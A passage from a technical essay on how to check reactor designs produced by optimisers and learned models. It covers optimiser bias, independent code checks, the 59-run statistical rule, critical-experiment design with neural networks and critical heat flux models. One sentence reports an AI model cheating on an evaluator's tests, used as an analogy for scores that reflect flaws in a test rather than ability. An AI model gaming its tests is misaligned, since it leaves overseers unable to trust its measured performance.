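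The NRC treats a plant's history as evidence in its own proposal. An applicant could use Appendix T only for a copy of a plant already built and operated, with no changes to the design or manufacture of the parts that matter for safety. The agency reasons that the first plant supplies finished design details, trained workers and operating data, so it may no longer need to inspect suppliers for the copies. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested reconsidering this limit, partly because suppliers might otherwise have to run separate quality programmes for the first plant and its copies. Lifting the limit would simplify the paperwork, but a first plant would still have no history to use as evidence. The NRC plans to publish the final rule in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

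Engineers can check most safety requirements on the finished design, because these requirements concern the plant itself, such as its temperatures, pressures and dimensions. The Korean agents' molten-salt reactor failed several checks of this kind. An engineer could tell that its neutron multiplication factor, k, was too low without knowing that a language model had written the report.

But some requirements concern things that the drawings don't show. British applicants must show why they did not choose something safer, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists a quantitative assessment of design alternatives among the foundations of an NRC review. The final design doesn't show which alternatives were rejected. An optimiser may have scored thousands of them, which could make this part of the case unusually strong if it scored them on safety and someone kept the results. Ageing is even harder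 to check, because inspecting a new fuel block can't show whether it will crack after five years of neutron damage.

Restricting the search can make the finished design easier to check. In *Topology Optimization of Cooling Channels Using Dual-Type Moving Morphable Components*, Hirotani, Shintani and colleagues (2026) designed cooling channels for electronics. Their program first arranged walls to direct the flow, then fixed the walls and added fins to improve the cooling. The shapes were easier to interpret and better suited to manufacture than those from the conventional method, which lets material appear at any point on a grid. Working in two stages also improved the score, so in this case the restriction did not make the result worse. This is one study of electronics, but it suggests that a nuclear designer should at least try a search built from parts an inspector can name.

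The equations for neutrons and heat are the same whether a person or a program proposes the shape, so a physics code that works for a human design should work for an identical one from a program. How well such codes work for unfamiliar shapes is a large, separate question. The search also creates a narrower problem. An optimiser looks for designs that score well, and a design can score well either because it is good or because errors in the code make it look better than it is.

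Suppose that a code's error in the peak fuel temperature has a standard deviation of 20 °C, and that an optimiser scores 10,000 equally good designs. If the errors are independent, the largest underestimate will average about 3.85 standard deviations, so the winning design will look about 77 °C cooler than it is. An engineer who draws three cores by hand and keeps the best would be misled by only about 17 °C on average. Real candidates resemble each other and share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller than this. Still, a large number of trials is a reason to distrust the margin, and a reviewer can't learn that number from the design alone.

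Running the same code again does not help, because it will repeat the error that made the design look better than it is. In the reinforcement-learning study of fuel assemblies, CASMO-4 scored the patterns during the search. An engineer who reran CASMO-4 on the best pattern would learn little except whether someone had copied it correctly. The checker needs a tool that the search did not use, preferably a more detailed one. A slower tool can be practical because the checker may need only a few calculations, whereas the optimiser needed thousands. *Highly Optimized Full-Core Reactor Simulations on Summit* (2021) describes flow simulations of whole cores, including one filled with 352,000 fuel pebbles. Engineers already use such simulations to test simpler models that treat the pebbles as a uniform porous material. Those simpler models were not designed to predict accurately how flow resistance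 varies across the core.

The law requires a design to be checked by people who did not work on it, and the regulator adds its own reviewers, which is more scrutiny than most engineering gets. But experienced reviewers rely on a sense of which numbers look odd, which they learned from familiar kinds of design. They may not know which numbers look odd for channels that no person would have drawn. Heavy workloads and too much trust in polished documents can weaken the check further. Separate teams may also share the same assumptions if they learned from the same handbook and use the same data.

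### An antenna, a circuit and a proof

NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, carried a machine-designed antenna that engineers accepted because of its performance. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how Lohn, Hornby and colleagues used two evolutionary algorithms, the family that includes the genetic algorithm, to design antennas for the mission. The results looked like bent paper clips. The team built and measured the best antenna from each algorithm and compared both with a helix that a contractor had designed by hand.

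All four premises are nearly true here. An antenna has a short list of requirements, mainly how strongly it sends and receives in each direction and whether it survives a launch. Engineers can test a real antenna against these requirements instead of trusting a simulation, and they can build another if the first one fails. Even so, the mission's requirements changed while the antennas were in flight tests, so the team adjusted the algorithms slightly and evolved new designs. The original antennas had met the original requirements, but engineers could not have learned from checking against them that the mission would need something different.

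Adrian Thompson's circuit was remarkable science but less successful engineering. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used a genetic algorithm to set the connections in a small area of a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. He scored every candidate by loading it onto the real chip and measuring its output. After thousands of generations, the circuit succeeded without a clock, the steady pulse that normally synchronizes a digital circuit. Some parts that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) explains. A few of these parts had no connection leading to the output. The circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular piece of silicon, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another area of the same chip.

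The circuit passed a real measurement, but the requirement was flawed because it did not mention other chips. Electronics engineers usually prevent this problem without thinking about it, because their design conventions keep circuits robust and predictable. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* points out that relaxing these conventions lets a search use features of its surroundings that nobody specified. A reviewer could easily have exposed the weakness by trying a second chip. The best reason to try one came from the history of the search, which had used only one chip.

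A core optimiser usually works in simulation, so it can exploit quirks of the physics code rather than those of a real piece of material. Measuring a prototype core would expose this, just as testing Thompson's circuit on a second chip would have exposed its dependence on the first, but a prototype core is much more expensive than a chip.

Mathematics is the clearest case in which origin is irrelevant. A program can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a million random attempts, and even if it is longer than anyone would read. People still have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine. They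 also have to read the theorem and judge whether it states what they meant, because the kernel cannot check that.

A reactor has no equivalent of the kernel because its requirements concern metal, gas and neutrons, and no set of rules for manipulating symbols can establish how a real piece of metal will behave. The physics codes are large programs that depend on measured data and fitted relations, so checkers who use them have to take far more on trust than those who use a kernel. The finished plant also differs a little from the drawings and changes with age, and nobody can prove that the list of accidents is complete. Formal proof can still help with some parts of a plant, such as showing that the logic of a shutdown system always sends the signal to insert the rods when two of its four sensors read too high. Engineers still have to test whether the sensors read correctly and whether the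 rods move when the signal is sent.

### Checking the Oak Ridge core

The simplified Oak Ridge core, in which a program chose the width of the helium channels, shows how the three methods in Criterion III each cover part of the checking. A reviewer needs only the finished shape, the power and the materials to start.

The first thing to check by hand is the flow of helium. The heat that a gas carries away equals its mass flow times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. Helium takes about 5,190 joules to warm one kilogram by 1 °C. If the 3-megawatt core warms the helium by 200 °C, the flow must be

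3,000,000 ÷ (5,190 × 200) ≈ 2.9 kg per second.

No choice of channel shape can change this total, so a document that gives 1.5 kg per second for the same power and temperature rise contains a mistake. However, the total does not determine how the flow divides between the channels. A block that produces 1.5 times the average heat but receives only the average flow will warm its helium by 300 °C.

Geometry is also quick to check. Nine complete rings of hexagonal blocks around a central one make 271 blocks, with 19 in a row across the middle. If they fill a core one metre wide, each block is about 5.3 cm across. The published account is inconsistent about whether 2.5 cm is the fuel cylinder's diameter or its radius, and the geometry helps to settle which is right. A cylinder with a radius of 2.5 cm just fits in the block. A cylinder with a diameter of 2.5 cm could not contain the widest channel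 that the optimiser was allowed to choose, which had a radius of 2.4 cm. That limit also needs explaining, because even in the larger cylinder a channel that wide would leave a wall of fuel only 1 mm thick.

A slightly longer calculation gives the temperature difference across the fuel. If all the heat flows inwards to the helium, the difference between the outer and inner surfaces of the fuel cylinder is

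ΔT = (q ÷ 2κ) × [R² ln(R ÷ r) − (R² − r²) ÷ 2]

where q is the heat produced in each cubic metre of fuel, κ is how well the fuel conducts heat, R is its outer radius and r is the radius of the channel. Take an average block, with an outer radius of 2.5 cm, a channel radius of 1 cm and an assumed conductivity of 10 watts per metre per degree. The difference comes to about 130 °C. If the channel radius is halved to 5 mm, the difference doubles to about 260 °C. So channel width does matter a great deal, and the published average of 291 °C for the optimised core is at least the right order of magnitude. The formula would catch an error of a factor of ten. It could not tell 291 °C from 400 °C, since the conductivity is a guess.

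Most of the remaining questions need a second physics code or a test:

| Question about the core | Check | Result that would send the design back |
|---|---|---|
| Can the helium carry the heat? | Hand calculation | A stated flow far from 2.9 kg/s for a 200 °C rise |
| Do the blocks fit? | Hand calculation | Fuel cylinders wider than about 5.3 cm |
| Can the core sustain a chain reaction, and can the control rods stop it? | Second neutron code | A disagreement on k that the codes' known uncertainties can't explain |
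| How hot is the hottest fuel? | Second flow code, then a heated test | A peak above the limit once the uncertainty is added |
| Does the core stay cool if the helium stops circulating? | Second code for accidents, then a heated test | Fuel that passes its limit before the decay heat falls |
| Do the printed channels match the drawings? | Measurement of printed blocks | Radii outside the range that the calculations covered |
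| Does the fuel survive years of heat and neutrons? | Tests on irradiated samples | More cracking, swelling or loss of conductivity than the design assumed |

OpenMC would be a convenient second code for checking the neutron calculations, but it uses the same random-path method as the Oak Ridge team's MCNP and may use the same tables of nuclear data. Agreement between the two would be good evidence against a programming mistake but poor evidence that the data are correct. The second team should also build its model from the drawings, because copying the first team's input file would copy any errors in it, such as a radius entered as a diameter.

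The flow needs a second code because the channels connect the same inlet and outlet, so more helium goes through the ones that resist it least. The widest permitted channel has 576 times the area of the narrowest, and each channel can widen and narrow several times along its length. No simple formula reliably predicts how the flow divides between such channels. In *Thermofluid topology optimization for cooling channel design*, Navah, Lamarche-Gagnon and Ilinca (2023) designed cooling channels for industrial moulds using an optimiser that describes a shape as a grid in which cells can be partly solid and partly open. This blurs the walls, so they made a new computational mesh that followed the optimised design's actual surface. A reviewer of the Oak Ridge core could go further and use the measured surface of a printed block, with its roughness and small errors.

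Only a test can show how the printed material behaves. Engineers could scan the blocks with X-rays to measure the hidden channels, blow hot helium through a group of them, and expose samples to neutrons in a research reactor. The samples matter most for this core because the Oak Ridge study did not calculate the stresses in the fuel. If neutron damage made the fuel conduct heat half as well, the temperature difference across every block would double, according to the formula above. An engineer could then no longer assume that the channel shape chosen by the search was still the best, or even a good one.

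## Whether simulations can be trusted for an unfamiliar design

Most checks on an unfamiliar core depend on physics codes, so engineers need reasons to trust those codes. They verify a code by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements to see how well the equations fit reality. A code with no programming mistakes can still give wrong predictions for a reactor, and this is more likely if the reactor has an unusual shape.

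### Verifying and validating a code

An engineer can verify a code without building anything, for example by running it on a problem with a known exact answer or by repeating a calculation in finer detail. Flow codes divide space into small cells, and smaller cells should bring the result closer to the true solution of the equations. Suppose a code predicts a peak fuel temperature of 900 °C with cells 4 mm wide, 930 °C with 2 mm cells and 937.5 °C with 1 mm cells. The first halving of the cells raises the result by 30 °C and the second by 7.5 °C, a quarter as much. Many numerical methods should converge at this rate, and if the pattern continues, the results will approach 940 °C. If the changes shrank more slowly or varied erratically, the engineer would suspect a mistake in the program or cells that were still too large.

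None of this shows that real fuel would reach 940 °C. If the engineer had entered the wrong conductivity for the fuel, the code would still settle on an answer, but it would be the wrong one. *EASY-II* (2013) gives a real example from a code that calculates how materials become radioactive when neutrons hit them. The paper compares the code's predictions with the heat measured from samples of yttrium oxide that a Japanese facility had irradiated for five minutes and for seven hours. The code predicted the early heat well but seemed to underestimate the later heat by about 20%. Software tests alone would probably not have revealed this discrepancy.

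The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a guide for the agency's own reviewers, explains where such errors usually enter. Every flow code starts from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which holds in any reactor. But there are more unknowns than conservation equations, so programmers add "closure relations", such as a formula for how quickly a hot surface gives up heat to a passing fluid. Researchers usually fit these formulas to experiments, and the formulas hold over a much narrower range of conditions than the conservation laws do. For example, a simple cooling law that ignores radiated heat will fail in a very hot core, even though energy is still conserved there. An unfamiliar design is therefore most likely to expose errors in a code's fitted formulas.

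### How the NRC judges an accident calculation

Regulatory Guide 1.203, which dates from 2005, describes how applicants should build and test the codes they use for accidents. The reviewers' guide covers the same subject and is meant to complement it, as NRC (2006) explained. For a large pipe break in a water-cooled reactor, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Define the accident and the quantities of interest.** Analysts describe the plant's starting state, the break and everything that follows. The quantities are those with legal limits, such as the peak temperature of the cladding, which must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), and the amount of cladding that oxidises.
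2. **Rank the phenomena.** Experts list the physical processes that could affect those quantities and rank them by importance. The code needs an accurate model of each important process and can treat the others more crudely.
3. **Gather scaled tests.** Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as heat passing from a hot rod to steam. Integral tests combine many processes, usually in a small version of the plant. A small rig can't reproduce everything at once, so analysts have to identify what it distorts and how much that matters.
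4. **Assess the code.** Analysts freeze one version of the code and compare it with the tests over the full range of conditions in the accident. They have to compare all the important measurements, because errors can cancel. The NRC cites a case in which a code predicted the peak cladding temperature well while getting the amount of steam in the core wrong.
5. **State the uncertainty.** The combined uncertainty of the code and of the plant's condition must be smaller than the margin to the limit.

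Ranking phenomena by importance is probably the weakest step for a novel design. The NRC acknowledges that early rankings can rely heavily on expert opinion and recommends revising them as results come in. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticises the process for leaving such subjective evidence implicit, which makes validation less transparent. Experts whose experience is with straight channels might rank the eddies in a widening channel as unimportant. The code would then not have to model eddies well, the applicant would have no reason to pay to test them, and the stated uncertainty would not account for them.

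A code that the NRC has already approved can have the same problem. Reviewers can skip the parts they have examined before only if nothing new invalidates the earlier approval, including the range of conditions it covered. Under NRC guidance on cooling calculations, the listed models are acceptable only "in a generic sense", and applicants still have to justify them for a particular plant. For some new reactors, the necessary measurements may not exist. *Advanced Tools for Advanced Reactors* (Renfrow, 2021), a student policy paper, reported that the NRC had publicly acknowledged needing more experimental data to validate its codes for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

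### How a new shape leaves the validation domain

A simulation code's validation domain is the range of conditions and shapes over which someone has compared its results with measurements. A design with a new shape can fall outside that range even if the coolant, flow rate and temperature stay the same.

Engineers often estimate the cooling in a channel with a formula that researchers fitted to turbulent flow through long, straight pipes. Textbooks recommend it above a Reynolds number of about 10,000. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, and for a round channel it is

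Re = 4m ÷ (πDμ)

where m is the mass flow, D is the channel's diameter and μ is the viscosity. Suppose that 0.01 kg of helium flows through a channel each second at about 500 °C. In a channel 2 cm wide, the Reynolds number is about 17,000 and the formula applies. If the channel widens to 4 cm, the number falls to about 8,500 and the formula no longer applies.

The formula also assumes that the gas has travelled at least about ten diameters through a straight pipe, so that the flow has settled into a steady pattern. In a 2 cm channel, this takes 20 cm. If the channel's taper changes every 10 cm, as in the Oak Ridge core, the flow may never settle. Where a channel widens sharply, the flow can also separate from the wall and leave a slow eddy that cools the fuel poorly. The straight-pipe tests had no such eddies. A code that uses this formula would still produce a smooth, plausible temperature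 profile, possibly without any warning.

An optimiser changes many features at once, which makes it more likely to produce a design outside the range of existing tests. An engineer who adjusts one dimension of a proven core usually stays much closer to the measurements. Suppose tests cover the middle 90% of the values a search could choose for each feature. If a design has ten independent features, a random choice falls within all ten tested ranges only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 50 features, the figure is about 0.5%. Even a design within every range may combine the features in a way nobody has tested.

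A simulation code may still be accurate outside its validation domain, but nobody has measured its error there, so the applicant can't state an uncertainty with any confidence.

### The 59-run rule

Some uncertainty comes from the plant rather than the code. Nobody knows exactly how large a break will be or how well the fuel will conduct heat during an accident. Analysts therefore assign each uncertain input a range of likely values, draw a random value from each range, run the code, and repeat with new draws. They also need to know how many runs are enough.

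US rules on emergency cooling require a "high probability" that the results stay within the limits. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a 2015 paper by Shockling of the reactor company Westinghouse, in practice this has come to mean 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes lie below the calculated bound. The number of simulation runs needed can be derived from this standard.

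Call T the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. A single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T, so the chance that N independent runs all fall below it is 0.95ᴺ. In that case even the hottest run is too cool to serve as a bound. Otherwise at least one run reaches T, and the hottest run is a valid bound. The confidence is therefore

1 − 0.95ᴺ

which is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.952 for 59. Analysts can run the code 59 times and use the hottest result.

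The argument works for any number of uncertain inputs and doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution of results. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying method in 1941. The German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Hallee notes that many methods accepted by the NRC use it or something similar. Higher standards require more runs, such as 459 to bound 99% of outcomes with 99% confidence, or 93 to bound both the peak temperature and the oxidation at the usual 95% levels.

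More elaborate forms of the rule are still in use. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report* (2025) describes a Westinghouse method that uses such statistics to show that heavily used fuel would be very unlikely to burst its cladding in an accident. A subcommittee found the method sound.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object that the result depends too much on luck. If two teams each run the same code 59 times, either team is equally likely to get the higher maximum. In a simulated example, their first set of 59 runs had a maximum of about 45, and 1,000 further sets had maxima ranging from 22 to 132. They also propose testing any such method on a plant where 1% of the possible states breach a limit. On that test, 59 runs would miss every dangerous state about 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). The rule deals only with the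 95% level, so it was never meant to find states that rare, but someone who reads "95% confidence" in a safety case could easily expect it to.

More runs make the bound less variable. Shockling took about 2,700 accident results from earlier Westinghouse analyses, treated them as the full set of possible outcomes and drew random samples from them 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the full set was 966 °C. With 59 runs the bound averaged 1,049 °C, 83 °C too high. With 181 runs analysts can use the fifth-highest result, and the average excess fell to 39 °C. About 5% of the bounds were too low at both sample sizes, as the theory predicts, but those from the larger samples fell short by less.

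The 59-run bound applies to what the code predicts. As Shockling points out, it would apply directly to a real plant only if the code were perfect, which it never is, so analysts deliberately make their codes pessimistic. They know how much pessimism to add for a familiar reactor because they have measurements. If a code's predicted temperatures were 83 °C too low for an unfamiliar core, the average 59-run bound would only just match the true 95% level, and roughly half of all analyses would fall short of it, even though analysts would still report 95% confidence in each one.

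Random scatter in a code can make the bound safer. When Shockling added errors with a standard deviation of 44 °C to the sampled results, the confidence rose from 95% to about 97%, because the rule uses the highest result, which scatter pushes up. An optimiser looking for a cool core picks the lowest prediction, which scatter pushes down, so the chosen design can look cooler than it is.

### Errors that flatter the winning design

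When an optimiser uses a surrogate model to compare peak fuel temperature across 10,000 equally good designs, it picks the one whose temperature the surrogate underestimates most. If the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 °C, that underestimate averages about 3.85 standard deviations, so the chosen design looks about 38 °C cooler than it is. Engineers could test the same surrogate on randomly chosen designs and find no bias.

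The error that makes the winning design look cooler than it is grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 25 °C with 100 to about 49 °C with a million. It shrinks if the designs' true peak temperatures also vary. If they vary with a standard deviation of 20 °C, the winner looks about 86 °C cooler than the average design, and about 17 °C of that is error. The search has still found a much better core than average, so the error is a reason to distrust the winning score rather than to avoid optimisers.

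METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the same problem in another setting in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. When a model cheats, a high score can come from a flaw in the test rather than from ability.

The 59-run rule offers no protection if the optimiser uses the resulting bound to score designs. If it calculated a 59-run bound for each of 10,000 designs, about 485 of the bounds would be too low by chance, and choosing the design with the lowest bound would favour designs with those errors. A fresh set of 59 runs on the chosen design would remove this bias, provided the team accepts the result whatever it is. An analyst who ran three sets and kept the lowest bound would have only about 86% confidence in it.

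Rechecking the finalists with an independent physics code exposes the surrogate's own errors, but not errors that both share. For example, the surrogate's 10 °C error might have two independent parts, 8 °C from imperfect imitation of the physics code and 6 °C from mistakes in the nuclear data that code used. Independent errors combine as squares (64 + 36 = 100), so the 38 °C error in the winner's favor divides in the same proportion, with about 24 °C from imitation and 14 °C from the data. A second code that uses the same data would expose the 24 °C but not the 14 °C.

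Different simulation codes commonly use the same nuclear data, so they can agree and still be wrong. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (Savage, Burnett and Price, 2026) used two independently written codes, OpenMC and Serpent, to calculate k for a fuel container in three conditions. The results never differed by more than 0.0015, but both codes used the same nuclear data library. If that library overstated the chance of fission in uranium-235 by 1%, and each 1% of error raised k by 0.3%, both codes would overstate k by 0.3%. Comparing their results would not reveal this error, even though it is more than twice the largest difference between them.

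### Critical experiments designed with a neural network

Engineers have to take measurements to find an error that every code shares. In a critical experiment, they assemble fuel and other materials and adjust the arrangement at very low power until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The real k is then 1, so if a code gives 1.004 for the same arrangement, its result is 0.004 too high.

Some machines hold half of the material on each side of a split table, and operators control the reaction by moving the halves together or apart. Argonne National Laboratory ran such machines between 1955 and 1990. Researchers filled their grids of steel tubes with interchangeable plates, so one machine could imitate many reactors. Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a new one, SPARC, for assemblies of up to 24 tonnes.

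An experiment is useful only if the same data errors affect it and the system that engineers care about. They measure this with a correlation coefficient,

cₖ = SₜᵀCS ÷ √[(SₜᵀCSₜ)(SᵀCS)]

where S lists how strongly the experiment's k responds to each item of nuclear data, Sₜ is the same list for the target system, and C describes how uncertain the data are and which errors go together. A value of 1 means that any error in the data would shift k in the same direction in both systems and by amounts in a fixed ratio. Analysts often look for at least 0.9. An earlier study of the container that Savage and colleagues examined required an extra safety allowance below 0.8.

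The container is a steel and lead cask for transporting fuel. It may carry uranium enriched to as much as 20%, which many advanced reactors need, and its owner would have to show that a chain reaction couldn't start even if water got in. The team modelled the cask dry, flooded with a small amount of boron (a neutron absorber), and flooded with much more boron. It then designed an experiment for each condition:

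- The experiment was a cube two metres across, which the team divided into a 64 by 64 grid of square columns. Each column held enriched uranium dioxide, stainless steel, borated aluminium or polyethylene. Because the grid was symmetric, the search had 1,024 free choices, which allow about 10⁶¹⁶ arrangements.
- The team generated 5,000 arrangements with a random rule that made each column tend to copy its neighbours, and used OpenMC to calculate how k responded to the data in each one. It trained a neural network on 3,000 of them and kept the rest for checking.
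- The network could estimate how a small change in any column would alter cₖ. A column can't be 60% steel, so the search gave each material a probability and gradually pushed the probabilities towards a single choice.
- For each condition of the cask, the team started from 500 random grids, improved them over 2,000 steps and recalculated the best ones with OpenMC.

| Condition of the cask | cₖ predicted by the network | cₖ recalculated with OpenMC | k of the experiment |
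|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| Flooded, less boron | 0.846 | 0.813 | 1.065 |
| Flooded, more boron | 0.927 | 0.933 | 1.079 |

The network predicted better scores for two of its three winning designs than OpenMC calculated. For the flooded cask with less boron, the recalculation removed about a fifth of the predicted improvement over the random starting grids. The search also seems to have moved towards the kind of arrangement the network predicted least accurately. Its error on 100 regular patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric squares, was about 3.5 times as large as on ordinary test arrangements, and its predictions were worst for very fine mixtures. All three winning designs were more finely mixed than a typical training example. Yet the design for the flooded cask with more boron scored a little better in the recalculation than predicted, even though its average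 neutron energy was slightly outside the training range.

That design is also the most useful result, because the earlier study found no existing experiment with a cₖ of 0.8 or higher for the same condition. The design for less boron adds little, since 130 existing experiments already reached 0.8. The design for the dry cask would not work as a critical experiment because its k is below 1. Savage and colleagues did not include k, cost or ease of construction in the objective, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

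The scores also cover only four nuclear reactions. They omit neutron absorption by boron, although borated aluminium fills about a third of each design, and by uranium-238, which makes up 80% of the uranium. Fission in uranium-235 causes most of the uncertainty in k, so the omissions may not matter much, but an engineer should recalculate cₖ with the full set of reactions before anyone orders the plates.

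Even an experiment with a high cₖ leaves much of the uncertainty in the target's k. If the data errors are normally distributed and the experiment is measured perfectly, the fraction that remains is √(1 − cₖ²), which is 44% at a cₖ of 0.9 and 36% at 0.933. Engineers usually need several experiments that respond to different parts of the data.

Designing experiments is a fairly safe use for a neural network. A bad prediction could waste an expensive experiment, but the measurement would still be real, and engineers could use another simulation code to work out which reactors it is relevant to. A similarly bad prediction about a reactor could hide a lack of safety margin.

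### Prototypes and start-up tests

Critical experiments run at such low power that they reveal almost nothing about cooling or damage to materials. Separate-effects tests can fill some of these gaps. For an unusual cooling channel, engineers should also test some shapes between a straight pipe and the final design to see where the code's predictions start to become inaccurate.

A prototype reactor also tests how the parts affect one another. It can reveal a process that nobody thought to include in the ranking, which separate-effects tests aren't designed to do. But it is expensive, and it validates the codes mainly for similar designs. If an optimiser later produces a different core, the applicant has to show that the prototype's results still apply.

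In start-up tests on the actual plant, operators typically load the fuel, bring the reactor to criticality at very low power, and measure how strongly the control rods and changes in temperature affect reactivity. They then raise the power in stages and compare each stage with the predictions. If they find a large disagreement at low power, they can stop before the core contains much radioactivity or decay heat.

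Some start-up tests can also check safety features. The Xe-100, a helium-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, relies partly on natural processes, rather than pumps and operators, to keep its fuel cool. A draft by a member of ACRS listed demonstrating these features without the automatic shutdown system among the highest priorities for reviewing the first plant. Operators ran a similar test in 1986 at the EBR-II reactor in Idaho. They disabled the automatic shutdown and turned off the main coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power, and its power fell by itself.

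These tests come late, when the company has already paid for the plant and has strong reasons to explain away a bad result. Operators also can't deliberately break the largest pipe, and tests on fresh fuel can't show how it will behave after years of neutron damage. The reviewers' guide treats measurements from real plants mainly as supporting evidence, because NRC staff found that plant instruments usually don't record enough detail to test individual models.

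Start-up tests are most useful for fuel changes in existing reactors. Operators of pressurised-water reactors already make low-power measurements after refuelling, so they would test a fuel arrangement chosen by a learning system within days of loading it. The rest of the plant has run for years, and engineers can rearrange the fuel if the results are bad.

### Whether detailed simulation can replace tests

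Some engineers hope that very detailed simulations will replace part of this testing. A flow test takes time to build and may have only a few dozen sensors, while a simulation gives the temperature everywhere and can cover conditions too dangerous to test. The most detailed flow codes also calculate turbulent eddies directly, so they need fewer fitted formulas, which may be wrong for a new shape.

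The NRC's reviewers' guide accepts closure relations that come from "detailed first-principle calculations" as well as from experiments. But it expects reviewers to make sure that someone has compared those relations with separate-effects tests over the full range of the accident, so even a formula derived from a detailed simulation has to be confirmed by measurement.

The case for replacing tests with simulations is fairly strong for helium flowing through an unusually shaped channel, because physicists have known the equations for the flow of a single gas since the nineteenth century. If a detailed code predicts the results for several different channels before engineers see the measurements, they have good reason to trust it on another channel of the same general kind. The applicant might then need a handful of channel tests instead of dozens.

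More computing power helps much less with nuclear data and materials. It can't reveal a wrong number in a data library, because the library is an input to the simulation. The conductivity of a printed fuel block after five years in a reactor is also an input, and if that value is wrong, using smaller cells won't correct it. Boiling is an intermediate case. The basic physics is known, but simulating every bubble in a whole core is still impractical, so codes need fitted formulas.

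If the optimiser used the detailed code in its search, running that code again would only repeat the errors that made the winning design look better than it is. An applicant who can afford only one flow test should therefore test the winning shape, preferably at the point where two independent codes differ most in the temperature they predict.

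## Learned models used as evidence of safety

An engineer who uses a learned model only to choose between designs can still check the selected design by other means. A wrong prediction matters much more if the applicant offers it as evidence that the plant will stay within a safety limit. Critical heat flux, the heat load at which boiling stops cooling the fuel properly, is a good example because researchers have already added neural networks that predict it to a program for analysing reactor cores.

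### Predicting when boiling stops cooling the fuel

Heat flux is the heat that crosses each square metre of a surface every second. In a water-cooled core, moderate boiling cools the fuel well, because bubbles carry heat away and fresh water replaces them. Above the critical heat flux, steam blankets the cladding, or the film of water on it dries out. Steam cools much less well than water, so the cladding can heat up by hundreds of degrees in seconds.

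Designers divide the predicted critical heat flux by the heat flux the fuel produces and keep this ratio above a limit that depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose measured values average 100% of the predictions, with a standard deviation of 10%. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of measurements exceed 83.6% of the prediction, so the limit should be about 1.20 (1 ÷ 0.836). If a better model halves the standard deviation to 5%, the limit falls to about 1.09 and the fuel can produce 10% more heat.

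This gives companies a strong commercial reason to want a better model, but they would use the extra accuracy to raise power. If the standard deviation is 5% in the laboratory but still 10% in real fuel, a rod at the new limit has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding its critical heat flux, rather than the intended one in twenty.

Nobody can yet calculate the critical heat flux of a fuel assembly reliably from basic physics, so engineers fit models to experimental data. A correlation is a formula with fitted constants. A look-up table lists values for set combinations of pressure, flow and steam content, and engineers interpolate between them. The best-known table, published by Groeneveld and colleagues in 2006, gives values for a tube 8 mm wide, which engineers correct for other widths. A neural network takes similar inputs and learns the relationship from the measurements.

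*Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) describes the measurements behind the 2006 table, which the NRC has made public. Experimenters collected the 24,579 points over 60 years, all with water in round tubes. The critical heat flux values run from 50 to 16,339 kilowatts per square metre.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, used the same database for an international machine-learning benchmark. *Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy* (2025) lists its tasks as identifying which inputs matter and building models that predict critical heat flux. The benchmark's summary recommends a set of inputs because models that used them predicted best. Researchers have tried many methods on this problem. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites support vector machines,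 ensembles of neural networks and models with physics built in, among others.

A model can do very well on such a benchmark and still be unproven for a reactor, for three reasons. First, reactor fuel is a bundle of rods with water between them, but the database covers water inside tubes. Second, a rod usually produces more heat near its middle than at its ends, which affects where boiling stops cooling it effectively. The benchmark's second phase covers this uneven heating, and *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) gathers published measurements for it. Third, if researchers pick test points at random, many will come from the same rigs as the training points, and a model can learn patterns specific to those rigs. Keeping all of one laboratory's measurements out of training and testing the model on them would be harder and more useful.

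*Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) tests six learned models, all trained on tube data, on square rod bundles. The models are used in CTF, a program that divides the water around the rods into parallel channels. Some are pure neural networks. The others are hybrids, which typically start from an older model (here Bowring's correlation or Groeneveld's table) and learn a correction to it.

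*Towards Overcoming Data Scarcity in Nuclear Energy* proposes adding synthetic points from a generative model to the database, to make the data more varied and so improve the predictive models. This may well help with training, but an applicant shouldn't count synthetic points as validation. The generative model was trained on the same tube experiments, so its output can't show how water boils in a shape that nobody has tested.

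### Are correlations black boxes too?

Defenders of neural networks can argue that engineers accepted black boxes long ago, because an empirical correlation is also a fit to data and its constants often have no physical meaning. On this view, regulators who accept a correlation because it agrees with experiments have no reason to reject a network that agrees better.

The familiar formula for cooling by turbulent flow in a straight pipe is a good example of what engineers accept:

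Nu = 0.023 Re⁰·⁸ Pr⁰·⁴

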